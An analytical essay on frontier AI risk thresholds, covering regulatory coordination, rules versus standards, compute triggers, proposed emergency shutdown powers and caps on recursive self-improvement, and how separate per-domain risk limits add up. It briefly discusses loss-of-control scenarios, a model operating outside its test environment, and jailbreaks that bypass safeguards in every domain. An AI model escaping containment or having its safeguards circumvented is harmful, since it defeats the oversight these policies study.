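A coordinating body could correct some of these faults by requiring every agency to report risk in the same units and to state its safety margin separately. This would expose the sixteenfold difference between the biologists and the engineers. The body could also assign each scenario that crosses domains to a named team.

The United States has the beginnings of such a body in the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton and the White House's science policy director to ask for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats. When Cantwell proposed federal safety standards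 in October, Stiffler's *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (2026) described the efforts of the states, the companies and the White House as separate and uncoordinated.

Much would depend on what happens when agencies disagree. If the coordinating body can only advise, each agency can keep its own margin. If it can overrule them, it needs its own view of how much risk is acceptable in every domain. The specialists would then advise it rather than set their own thresholds.

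A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Putting one department in charge would leave fewer gaps in responsibility. But the department would have to recruit its own virologists and security engineers or borrow them from other agencies, and it would still depend on the intelligence services for information about attackers. Neither a coordinating body nor a new department would supply the missing profession of experts on loss of control, although either could pay to train them.

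## Are separate triggers easier for regulators to read and enforce?

A regulator has to enforce a threshold, no matter who set it, against companies that can afford good lawyers. The regulator has to announce the threshold early enough for developers to plan around it, check whether a model has crossed it, prove a breach, and defend its decision in court. Supporters of separate triggers argue that a few specific thresholds make this work easier than one combined number would.

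Separate triggers make it clearer what needs fixing. A developer whose model crosses a cyber threshold knows which safeguards to improve, but it wouldn't know where to start if it learned only that its total risk was too high. Separate triggers also limit the damage a regulator can suffer from losing one court case. If a judge rejects the evidence behind a biological threshold, the cyber threshold can stay in force, whereas a successful challenge to one part of a combined estimate could discredit the whole estimate.

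A breach of a combined limit isn't always harder to prove, though. If a model's cyber risk alone exceeds the limit for total risk, the regulator can ignore the other domains, unless the model reduces the risk in one of them. Confirming that a model is within the limit is much harder, because that requires an estimate for every domain.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, whose content legislators fix before people act, from standards, whose content a court decides afterwards. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to obey the law if they can cheaply find out what it requires before they act. This matters a great deal for catastrophes, because a court ruling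 after an epidemic comes too late to prevent the harm.

Suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and $100,000 each time someone applies it, and a standard costs $1 million to write and $1 million each time. The rule is cheaper if people apply it more than ten times. Although there are few frontier developers, they release many model versions, so the rule could soon pass ten uses. However, if better tests or new kinds of attack force the regulator to write a new rule every year, the rule saves money only if people apply it more than about 11 times a year. A regulator with separate triggers for four domains would also have to write four rules.

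Some AI thresholds look like rules but work as standards. The companies' shared biological threshold depends on whether a model gives "significantly" more help than other resources, and a developer can't be sure what that means until someone in authority decides. A limit of 1% a year on the chance of a catastrophe is numerical, but nobody knows whether a model complies until experts have argued about the estimate. A threshold of "at least 30 of these 40 hacking exercises" would be a true rule. Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is, so a rule can run to hundreds of pages of test instructions while a standard can be a single word.

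Standards have an advantage over rules when companies know more than the regulator about the cost of safety. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* models a regulator that, under a standard, first watches what companies do, then works out their costs and sets a more suitable requirement. Companies that guessed wrong then pay to adjust, so standards work better when adjusting is cheap. An AI developer can add a filter to a model on its own servers fairly cheaply. It can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, which is a reason to have a firm rule before that kind of release. Standards also give companies a reason to act strategically, such as by making a cheap safeguard look expensive.

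Under California's SB 53, developers write the thresholds that the state then holds them to. A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to keep the wording vague. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law also gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California has since passed laws on independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors, which could fill part of this gap.

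### What experts want from a threshold

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, published in August 2025 by researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and other institutions, is the best evidence on what experts think thresholds should be like. In autumn 2024, the researchers invited 268 members of an OECD network drawn from government, business, universities and civil society, and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these 379 people, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

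| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Different types of harm should have different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
| Different capabilities should have different thresholds | 1.06 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| There should be thresholds for training compute | 0.28 |
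| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |

The statement about verification by outsiders had the highest average of the survey's 98 statements. But the survey covered what qualities thresholds should have, not which thresholds have them, so it doesn't show that separate triggers are easier to enforce.

The low score for a single risk threshold is also weaker evidence for separate domains than it looks. That statement was grouped with others about how many threshold levels there should be, so some people may have rejected it because they wanted a warning level below the limit. The statement about types of harm gave deaths and economic damage as its examples, and a cyberattack can cause both. The clearest support for separate triggers is the score of 1.06 for different capabilities.

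People who worked for private companies, about a fifth of the respondents, were less keen on outside scrutiny. Their average support for telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold was 0.5, against 1.33 for everyone else. They slightly opposed using compute thresholds to pick out systems for closer examination (−0.17), which the others favoured (0.79). The researchers warn that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable, because it never directly asked whether they are appropriate.

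### The clearest trigger covers every domain

Compute thresholds are the easiest triggers in AI law to enforce, and they apply whatever danger a model might pose. The European Union's is 10²⁵ operations and the American states' is 10²⁶. A developer can tell before training whether it will cross the threshold. For example, 20,000 chips that each carry out 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second together perform 10¹⁹ a second and reach 10²⁶ in about 116 days. An inspector could check this against the number of chips, the length of the training run and the electricity bill. A trigger that depends on a virologist's opinion of what counts as "significant" help is much harder to check.

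A compute threshold can be clear and still be a poor measure of danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below California's threshold, even though US government tests found them far easier to hijack or trick into giving forbidden answers than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The threshold also becomes less meaningful over time. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, training efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall tenfold in about four and a half years. Developers could then match the abilities of a model at today's American threshold using only the compute set by the European threshold. If California didn't change its threshold, its law would miss this new model but still cover an older, less efficient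 one with the same abilities.

Experts disagreed more about using compute to define thresholds than about any other statement in the survey. But they broadly agreed (1.20) that regulators shouldn't use compute alone to decide whether a system's risk is unacceptable. In the researchers' public consultation, 26 of 45 participants said compute thresholds should be combined with other kinds of threshold.

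Ease of enforcement is mainly a reason to choose a trigger that officials can measure easily. It supports separate triggers only where the tests in each domain give results that an outsider can repeat. A fixed set of hacking exercises might meet that condition, but an early-warning sign of loss of control probably would not. The enforcement argument therefore depends on the argument about testing, and both are weakest for the same dangers.

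### Proposals for stronger powers

The main proposals of late 2026 would give officials powers to act before a catastrophe, and most of these powers would apply across domains.

On 18 November, California released recommendations from a state agency advised by four outside experts. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards itself instead of leaving them to companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The recommendations are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with legislators on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

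Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also proposes that legislators authorise stronger measures now, so that officials don't have to wait for new laws in a crisis. Microsoft sells computing power to AI developers and builds its own models, so it has a commercial interest in how governments write these rules.

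| Proposal | What officials could observe | What officials could do |
|---|---|---|
| Governor of California | Independent test results from training through to use; reports of critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days; the compute developers use to automate AI research | Set standards; order a shutdown in an emergency; cap recursive self-improvement |
| Microsoft | Results of the government's own tests before release; further information and monitoring as risks grow | Set conditions on release; limit autonomous AI research in stages; restrict access to computing power |

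California's testing plan depends on how independent the testers are. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. Under the recommendations, the state could license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that companies no longer choose their own. Under Microsoft's plan, government testers would examine the most advanced models directly. They could use secret information about attackers, but the government would have to recruit them and build secure facilities for them.

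The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article on the trade website Bureau of AI, objects that identifying an "emergency" takes judgement rather than measurement. It makes the same criticism of the SAFE AI Act, a proposed federal law whose sponsors want to let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Officials would have to interpret these words under pressure, with whatever evidence they had.

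Kaplow's analysis suggests a partial defence of this vagueness. Emergencies are rare and varied, so a detailed rule would take a lot of work to write and might omit the one that happens. Legislators could still make the power more predictable by listing some events that count as emergencies, such as a model operating outside its test environment after the developer has failed to stop it. A general power would then cover unforeseen events. Either way, officials would need to test the shutdown procedure in advance, because a company can't obey an order to switch off a system it doesn't know how to stop.

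The cap on recursive self-improvement is easier to write as a rule. California wants developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI research, and that amount could become a separate trigger for this domain that officials can check. Developers would probably argue about which work to count, though, since an AI model that fixes a researcher's code helps with AI research without replacing the researcher.

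### Duties that change at a line

A threshold can make a tiny difference between models matter too much. A developer with $600 million in revenue avoids SB 53's main duties if it trains a model with 0.99 × 10²⁶ operations, but would face them all at 1.01 × 10²⁶. The 2% difference in compute can hardly make the larger model much more dangerous. California already softens one such jump by requiring only a high-level transparency report from developers that reach the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. Microsoft's graduated measures would soften others, but each extra step adds another threshold for companies to dispute.

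Companies also have a reason to stay just below a threshold. If the threshold is for compute, they can stop training early. If it is for capability, they can repeat a test and report only the lowest score. Suppose the threshold is 50 points, a model's true score is 52, and its test scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 3. A single test gives a score below 50 about 25% of the time, but a company that reports the lowest of four scores has a 69% chance of staying under the threshold. Regulators can prevent this by requiring companies to register each test in advance and report every result. They would find it harder to detect a company that makes little effort to bring out a model's dangerous abilities during testing.

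Survey respondents agreed (1.20) that Goodhart's law applies to thresholds, meaning that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. They agreed more strongly (1.44) that companies may play down risks to stay within a risk threshold. This is an argument against risk thresholds whether they cover one danger or all of them, because a company can more easily understate a probability estimate than a count of operations.

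### Moving the line

A company that sets its own threshold can also move it as its models get close. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes what Google did in 2025 when a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the company's early-warning level for cyberattacks. Google said later versions might reach the full threshold within months, so it had sped up its work on safeguards and begun putting a response plan in place. This is how an early warning should work, but the paper calls it "chilling" that Google alone decided where the threshold was, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next.

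Anthropic's 2025 policy went further by letting the company lower its safeguards if a competitor's equally dangerous model had weaker ones, on the grounds that its own model would then add little risk. The capability threshold would stay the same, but the company could use weaker safeguards for a model that crossed it. A regulator that enforced only the written policy would have to accept this because the policy allows it.

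Some revisions are justified. Experts in the survey strongly favoured updating thresholds often (1.47), and a compute threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. A regulator could allow for this by letting a company tighten a threshold at any time but relax it only for models that it hasn't started to train. The company would then have to argue for a looser threshold before it knew which model would benefit.

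### When no model has crossed a line

People may also mistake a model that hasn't crossed any threshold for a safe one. As DeepSeek's models show, a model can fall below a compute threshold and still be easy to misuse. A model may also pass because testers missed an ability or the danger is in a domain that nobody tests. Clear thresholds make the mistake more tempting. A company can advertise that its model passed every official test and, after an accident, tell a court that it did everything the regulator asked.

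The survey's respondents supported an arrangement that would make this harder. They wanted one threshold above which risks are unacceptable (1.25) and a lower one below which developers need no further safeguards (0.91). Between the two, developers would have to add safeguards unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90). Regulators could do something similar with test scores, which are easier to check than risk estimates. They could block the release of a model with a high score, and require a developer whose model scored in the middle range to justify each safeguard it left out.

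## If every domain passes, how large can the total risk be?

Even if every developer obeys every threshold, the thresholds together permit some total risk. When each threshold limits a probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe lies between the chance in the most dangerous domain and the sum of the chances in all the domains.

Suppose a regulator allows a model at most a 0.5% chance a year of causing a catastrophe in each of four domains: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and automated AI research. The regulator defines a catastrophe the same way in all four, and the model is exactly at every limit. The total risk is then between 0.5% and 2% a year.

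The total risk would be 0.5% if the four catastrophes always happened together, for instance because each required thieves to steal the same model. It would be 2% if no two could happen in the same year, perhaps because governments would shut the model down after the first. If the four were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.995⁴, so the total would be 1 − 0.995⁴, or 1.985%.

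If the catastrophes are independent, the total is therefore very close to the top of the range, not midway between the extremes. Adding the four chances overstates the total only because it counts years with two or more catastrophes more than once. Such years are extremely rare when independent catastrophes are each rare.

### When dangers share a cause

Real dangers are unlikely to be independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone finds a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that works in every domain. The chance of a catastrophe in each domain is 4.1% in a year with the jailbreak and 0.1% in a year without it. This averages to 0.5% a year for each domain, so the model still meets all four limits. The table compares this case with the others, assuming that the jailbreak is the only link between the domains and that each catastrophe kills 200,000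 people.

| How the four dangers are linked | At least one catastrophe in a year | Two or more in a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always happen together | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4,000 |
| They share a possible jailbreak | 1.90% | 0.096% | 4,000 |
| They are independent | 1.985% | 0.015% | 4,000 |
| No two happen in the same year | 2% | 0 | 4,000 |

The jailbreak hardly changes the chance of at least one catastrophe, but it makes two or more in a year about six times as likely as they would be if the domains were independent. If the testers never found the jailbreak, they would also estimate the risk in each of the four domains at 0.1%, a fifth of the true value.

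The last column doesn't change because expected deaths add up to the same total however the dangers are linked. If four catastrophes always strike together, once in 200 years, they kill 800,000 people each time, an average of 4,000 a year. If they never coincide, one of them kills 200,000 people about once in 50 years, which is the same average. A regulator that cares only about expected deaths can therefore add up the domains without studying the links between them. A regulator that especially fears the largest disasters has to study those links, because they determine how many people die in the worst year.

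Addition does require someone to count the extra deaths when disasters make each other worse, as when a cyberattack closes hospitals during an epidemic.

### Several developers

Limits on each developer don't cap the total risk across the industry. If five developers are all at the same four limits, the rules permit twenty risks of 0.5% a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year could then be as high as 10%, or about 9.5% if all twenty risks are independent. Over ten such years, also independent, the chance would be about 63%. This would probably surprise a legislator who voted for a limit of 0.5%. It is close to the worst case, though, since most developers would be below most of their limits in most years.

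The total also depends on what each limit applies to. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* observes that aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators set them per reactor-year. Neither kind of limit restricts the amount of activity, so if airlines fly twice as many hours, a limit per flight-hour permits twice as many accidents. Similarly, a limit for each AI model would permit more total risk every time a developer released another model, unless the old ones were withdrawn.

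Adding up the risk from each developer can overstate the total, because an attacker may need help from only one model. Suppose the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic is 0.1% without AI and 0.6% once at least one capable model is available. If two companies release equally capable models, each model adds 0.5 percentage points compared with a world without AI. Adding the two gives one percentage point, which is twice the true increase.

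The sum can also be far too low if each company counts the other's model as part of the baseline, as Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed in some cases. Each company then finds that its own model adds no risk, even though the two models together have made an epidemic six times as likely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* says it is unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' models, and warns that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

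A baseline without AI doesn't fully solve the problem either. One company's model might be good at designing pathogens and another's at planning their release. If an attacker needs both, neither model alone adds any risk, but the two together may add a lot. The sum is a reliable upper bound on the total only if someone counts every possible catastrophe against at least one developer.

### A less dangerous model can fail

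Under separate limits, a model can also fail while another with more total risk passes. Suppose three domains each have a limit of one unit of risk, say 100 expected deaths a year. A model that poses 0.9 units in each domain passes, with a total of 2.7. A model that poses 1.1 units of cyberattack risk and none elsewhere fails, although its total is less than half as large.

Even under stricter limits, a model that passes can have a higher total risk than one that fails. If the regulator halves every limit from 1 to 0.5, a model at 0.45 in each of three domains passes with a total of 1.35, while a model at 0.55 in one domain and zero in the others fails. The gap can be larger with more domains: with ten, a model that passes can have almost ten times the total risk of one that fails.

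The limits also influence which risks developers spend money to reduce. Suppose a model poses 1.1 units of risk in cyberattack and 0.9 in each of the other two domains, for a total of 2.9. The developer can pass by reducing the cyber risk by 0.1, which leaves a total of 2.8. If it reduced the biological risk by 0.8 instead, the total would fall to 2.1, but the model would still fail. Once a model meets the limit in a domain, the developer gains nothing under the rule by reducing that risk further.

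A limit on the total would rank the models correctly, but it could allow too much risk in one domain. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for continuously estimating AI risk, divides a risk budget among a system's datasets, hardware and models. It notes that a system can meet the total while one part exceeds its share, if other parts use less than theirs. Similarly, a total limit of two units across AI domains would allow a model to pose two units of cyber risk, twice what the separate limit permits.

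A regulator could set both kinds of limit, as the European Code does without giving figures. If the limits were 1 unit per domain and 2 in total, the model at 0.9 in each domain would fail because its total is 2.7. A model at 0.6 in each domain would pass with a total of 1.8, while the cyber model would fail at 1.1. A model with more total risk could therefore still pass while one with less failed, but the difference between them would be smaller. Ziosi and colleagues list as an open question whether one unacceptable risk should make a frontier model unacceptable overall. That is partly an ethical question, since people may object to a large risk in one domain for reasons other than its contribution to the total.

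### Splitting a domain doubles its allowance

The total also depends on how the regulator divides up the dangers. Suppose one limit of 0.5% covers chemical and biological weapons together. If the regulator splits them into two domains and sets a 0.5% limit for each, the rules now allow up to 1% total risk instead of 0.5%. The split doesn't make any model safer, though the regulator may believe it has made the rules more thorough.

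The company frameworks of 2025 would have had this problem if they had used probabilities. Google DeepMind had four domains with thresholds (not counting its exploratory levels for misalignment), OpenAI had three and Anthropic had two. If each domain had allowed a risk of up to 0.5%, the totals could have reached 2%, 1.5% and 1%. Anthropic's total would have been lowest because it covered fewer dangers, so it wouldn't have shown that Anthropic's models were safer. Cyberattacks were still a risk even though Anthropic's list left them out.

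The remedy is to tighten each limit as the number of domains grows. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends making a limit stricter when it covers fewer scenarios, and gives an example from American rocket launches. Regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and the pressure from a blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is close to the old total of 90 in a million.

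The change did affect which launches could go ahead. A launch with a debris risk of 60 in a million and no other hazards would have failed the old test but passes the new one. A launch with a risk of 29 in a million from each of the three hazards passes both.

### Individual and joint limits in mathematics

Engineers have studied a similar problem for more than sixty years. An electricity grid operator, for example, must plan how much each power station will generate before knowing how hard the wind will blow. No affordable plan can rule out an overloaded line, so the operator accepts a small chance of one.

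The operator can express this as an *individual chance constraint*, which limits each line's chance of overloading to 1%, or as a *joint chance constraint*, which limits the chance that at least one line in the grid overloads to 1%. If a grid has 50 lines and each meets its individual constraint, the chance that at least one overloads could be as high as 50%, or about 39% if the lines are independent.

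Charnes and Cooper developed the general method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959), and Miller and Wagner studied limits on the joint probability in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965). Hillier used individual constraints in *Chance-Constrained Programming with 0-1 or Bounded Decision Variables* (1966). He warned in a footnote that a single limit on the joint probability may be "more suitable, albeit less tractable" if the uncertain quantities in different constraints strongly depend on one another.

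*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (Geng and Xie, 2019) explains why chance constraints, particularly joint ones, are hard to work with. The operator has to calculate a probability that depends on every uncertain quantity at once, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of quantities grows. The acceptable plans also often don't form a convex set, so a mixture of two acceptable plans can be unacceptable. Many standard methods for finding the cheapest plan then fail.

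An individual constraint can be much simpler. If the load on a line follows a normal distribution, the operator only needs to check that the average load plus 2.33 standard deviations is below the line's capacity. This keeps the chance of an overload at 1% or less, and the operator doesn't need to know anything about the other lines.

Simulation can help with harder cases, but it takes many trials when the permitted risk is small. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) gives an example with 200 decision variables and a permitted risk of 1%. Under one standard guarantee, it takes 285,063 random scenarios to be 99% sure that the resulting plan is acceptable.

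The same difference helps explain why separate AI limits are attractive. Biologists can estimate the risk from pathogens without knowing how it is linked to cyberattack or loss of control. To calculate the exact chance of at least one catastrophe, a regulator would need to know those links, and it has almost no data on them. It can't run hundreds of thousands of realistic simulations either, because nobody has a reliable model to base them on.

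### Dividing up an allowed total

A regulator can guarantee a limit on the total risk without knowing how the dangers are linked. It sets that limit first, then divides all or part of it among the domains. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't exceed the sum of the chances in each domain, so if every domain stays within its share, the total stays within the limit. Mathematicians call this the Bonferroni approximation.

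In the example with four domains, the regulator could keep the total at 0.5% by allowing 0.125% for each. With five developers, each of the twenty limits would be 0.025%, or one in 4,000 a year.

The limits that provide this guarantee may be stricter than necessary. If the four catastrophes always happened together, four limits of 0.125% would hold the total to 0.125%, a quarter of what the regulator was willing to accept. The limits might then block useful models unnecessarily. If the four were independent, the total would be 0.499%, nearly the full allowance. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) notes that the method can be too cautious when the conditions are positively correlated, and sometimes very cautious even when the allowance is divided in the best possible way.

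Equal shares are common in practice. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) uses them in one of the methods it tests. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) explains that finding the best shares and the best plan at the same time usually makes the problem too hard to solve.

In some problems, however, a planner can do better than dividing the permitted risk equally. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a planner for vehicles such as small personal aircraft. In one example, passengers fly from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts and want at most a 0.001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. If flying close to the storm would save ten minutes and flying close to the no-fly zone would save none, it makes sense to allot most of the permitted risk to the storm. The planner adjusts the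 shares this way while keeping the total fixed.

A regulator could likewise give a larger share of the total risk to a domain where safety is expensive or the benefits are high. Campos and colleagues describe a similar risk budget for AI developers. Flexible shares reduce the cost of staying within the total, but the limits are still too cautious because they ignore how the dangers are linked.

Unlike AI regulators, the engineers can also usually measure the sources of uncertainty, such as the wind or the errors in an aircraft's position. For cases where the probabilities are uncertain, Geng and Xie describe a stricter version called an *ambiguous chance constraint*, which has to hold for every probability distribution in a chosen set. If regulators applied this to AI, a model would pass only if it met the limit under the most pessimistic estimate in the set. Forecasters disagree so widely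 about AI catastrophe that the choice of which estimates to include would matter more than the rest of the calculation.

### Risks missing from the sum

The sum is an upper bound only if no domain's figure is too low and every danger belongs to a domain. Scenarios that cross domains can break both conditions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* includes a diagram of one, in which terrorists steal a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and use the model to design, develop and release a biological weapon. The model's hacking ability might help with the theft, and its knowledge of biology might help with the weapon.

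Suppose the biologists estimate a yearly risk of 0.3%, assuming that the model stays on the developer's servers with its safeguards working. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that terrorists steal the model this year, and a 20% chance that they then use it to cause an epidemic. That adds 0.4%, so the biological risk is about 0.7%, above the 0.5% limit. If the security engineers count only the theft's economic damage, neither team's estimate will include the extra 0.4%.

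*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes that assessors examine pairs of a system's features, such as its capabilities and its knowledge of a subject, to find dangers that neither feature creates alone. Doing the same with a few domains is manageable, since four domains have only six pairs, but twelve have 66 pairs and more than 4,000 combinations of two or more. For combinations of three or more features, the paper recommends working from a list of known and imagined threats instead of checking every possibility. That seems sensible, but assessors could miss a combination that nobody thought of.

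Although adding the risks of different domains can't understate the total, the estimate for a single domain can be too low if it wrongly treats the steps of an attack as independent. If an attack has three steps and 10% of groups succeed at each, multiplying gives a 0.1% chance of success. But if the groups that can manage one step can also manage the other two, the chance is 10%, a hundred times higher. Murray and colleagues avoided this error by assuming at each step that the previous one had succeeded.

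Repeated attempts raise a similar problem. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of criminals trying to get phishing messages past an AI detector. After a hundred failures they have learned about the detector, so their next attempt is more likely to work. An analyst who treats every attempt as independent, with the same chance of success, will underestimate the risk of an eventual breach.

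Finally, some dangers may not be on anyone's list. The true upper bound is the sum of the listed risks plus the chance of a catastrophe from everything else. In the example with four domains, that is 2% plus an unknown amount. Ziosi and colleagues similarly point out that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, can't rule out unknown risks, and that relying on one may create a false sense of safety.

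A regulator could keep part of the total in reserve for such dangers. With a total of 0.5%, it could give 0.1% to each of the four domains and hold back the other 0.1%. *CENTRY* likewise requires the budget to leave room for any risk that its division into parts misses. A reserve is better than assuming that the list is complete, but nobody can show that 0.1% is enough.

### Capability thresholds put no limit on the total

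All of these calculations start with a limit on probability, which most AI companies don't have. Their capability thresholds don't specify how likely a catastrophe is when a model falls just below the threshold.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* observes that companies setting capability thresholds mostly consider whether a capability could cause great harm, and give little attention to how likely that harm is. As a result, thresholds in different domains may unintentionally permit very different levels of risk. A model just below its biological threshold might pose a yearly risk of 0.01%, while one just below its loss-of-control threshold might pose a yearly risk of 3%. Both would pass, and the test results wouldn't show the difference.

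An upper bound on the total requires an estimate of the largest risk that a passing model could pose in each domain, allowing for mistakes in testing. If there is a 5% chance that testers missed an ability, and a model with that ability poses a yearly risk of 4%, the possible mistake alone contributes 0.2 percentage points. The regulator could then add up the estimates for every domain as before. But companies hoped to avoid making such probability estimates by using capability thresholds. Without the estimates, the only mathematical limit on the total risk of a model that passes every test is 100%.

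## Is it irrational to judge each danger on its own?

Some philosophers argue that a fixed limit on risk contradicts itself, even if it covers only one danger. They developed the argument against absolutist moral theories, which forbid certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, however much good they would do. Such a theory also has to cover acts that only might be of the forbidden kind, and the obvious answer is to allow an act if the chance that it is forbidden is small enough. An AI rule that allows a release only when the risk of catastrophe is below some limit works the same way.

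### Two permitted shots

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, test this answer with a case retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a rescuer with a rifle can stop each skier only by shooting. Under the rescuer's moral theory, people should shoot a skier who means to kill but must not shoot one who doesn't know about the danger. The rescuer can't tell whether these skiers know about it or mean to kill.

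Suppose the theory allows at most a 1% chance of killing an innocent person, and each skier has a 0.6% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. Each shot is then within the limit. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.994², or about 1.2%, so shooting both exceeds it. The rescuer may therefore shoot either skier but not both. If the rescuer can hit both with one bullet, that shot carries a 1.2% risk and breaks the rule, although two bullets would have the same result.

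A limit on AI risk can produce the same pattern. If two models each pose a 0.6% yearly risk of causing an epidemic, both fall below a 1% limit. If one company sold them together as a single product, that product would exceed the limit.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, explains why an absolutist can't easily avoid setting a probability threshold somewhere between 0% and 100%. If the theory forbids any chance of a terrible act, such as killing someone, it forbids nearly everything, because almost any act has some tiny chance of killing someone. But if it applies only when people are certain, it almost never applies.

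Huemer also states the principle that the limit violates: if it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases where doing one act makes the other wrong, such as when cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off. They also exclude two AI models that are dangerous only together, so a regulator can approve either one but refuse the pair without contradicting itself. The principle does apply to the skiers, because neither shot makes the other more dangerous.

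The same problem affects rules that require an action. Huemer imagines a donor who would fund a artistic masterpiece over any amount of poverty relief, provided the chance of getting one is high enough. Two artists each fall just short of that chance, so the donor should fund neither alone, but their combined chance is high enough that the donor should fund both together. A regulator might likewise require any safeguard with at least a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe. It would not require two safeguards with a 0.6% chance each unless the developer described them as one package, because only together do they pass 1%.

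### Judging each choice, or each victim

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney replies that the limit should apply only to single choices. If each shot is permitted, so is the pair, because a pair of choices has no separate risk to judge. Tarsney treats the single bullet as two choices as long as the rescuer could also have shot either skier alone. If the rescuer can only shoot both or neither, there is one choice, with a 1.2% risk, and the rule forbids it. Tarsney admits this is very counterintuitive, since the same shot with the same risks becomes wrong because the rescuer had fewer options.

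Releasing an AI model often resembles the case with only one option. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block questions about pathogens and still let customers write code, so on Tarsney's view it makes separate choices about biology and cyberattack. A company that lets anyone download the model releases all its abilities at once. If the model poses a 0.6% risk in each domain, separate 1% limits would suit the first company, but the second would have to count the combined risk of 1.2%. Yet if the first company also makes every ability available, the public faces the same risk from each company.

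Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that the limit should protect individuals, because the ban on killing rests on what each person is entitled to object to. Neither skier faces more than a 0.6% risk of being wrongly shot, so neither has a stronger objection when the rescuer shoots both, and the number of bullets doesn't matter.

Huemer answers with the example of a soldier who can end a war in several ways but may not choose one that gives any person more than a 10% chance of being an innocent victim. This limit forbids shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. But it allows the soldier to destroy one of ten cities, picked at random by a computer, which would certainly kill a million innocent people, because each person in the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. The same could happen with AI, since most of its victims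 can't be identified in advance. A rule that no model may expose anyone to more than a one-in-a-million risk of death a year would allow a model that was certain to kill 8,000 of the world's eight billion people every year, provided everyone was equally likely to be among them.

The aim of protecting individuals doesn't justify separate limits for each domain either. The same person could die in an epidemic or in a hospital that has lost power, and someone who objects to a one-in-a-million risk has no reason to accept two such risks just because their causes differ. Huemer notes that the original contradiction returns when two acts threaten the same person. A regulator that set limits to protect individuals would have to add up each person's risks across all domains.

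### Judging whole plans

Another reply is to apply the limit to everything a person does, so that the rescuer may shoot one skier but not both. Huemer objects that this would make criminal justice impossible. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of punishing an innocent person, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 0.001%, a thousandth of that limit. If a million convicted defendants each had a 0.001% chance of being innocent, the chance that at least one was innocent would be above 99.99%.

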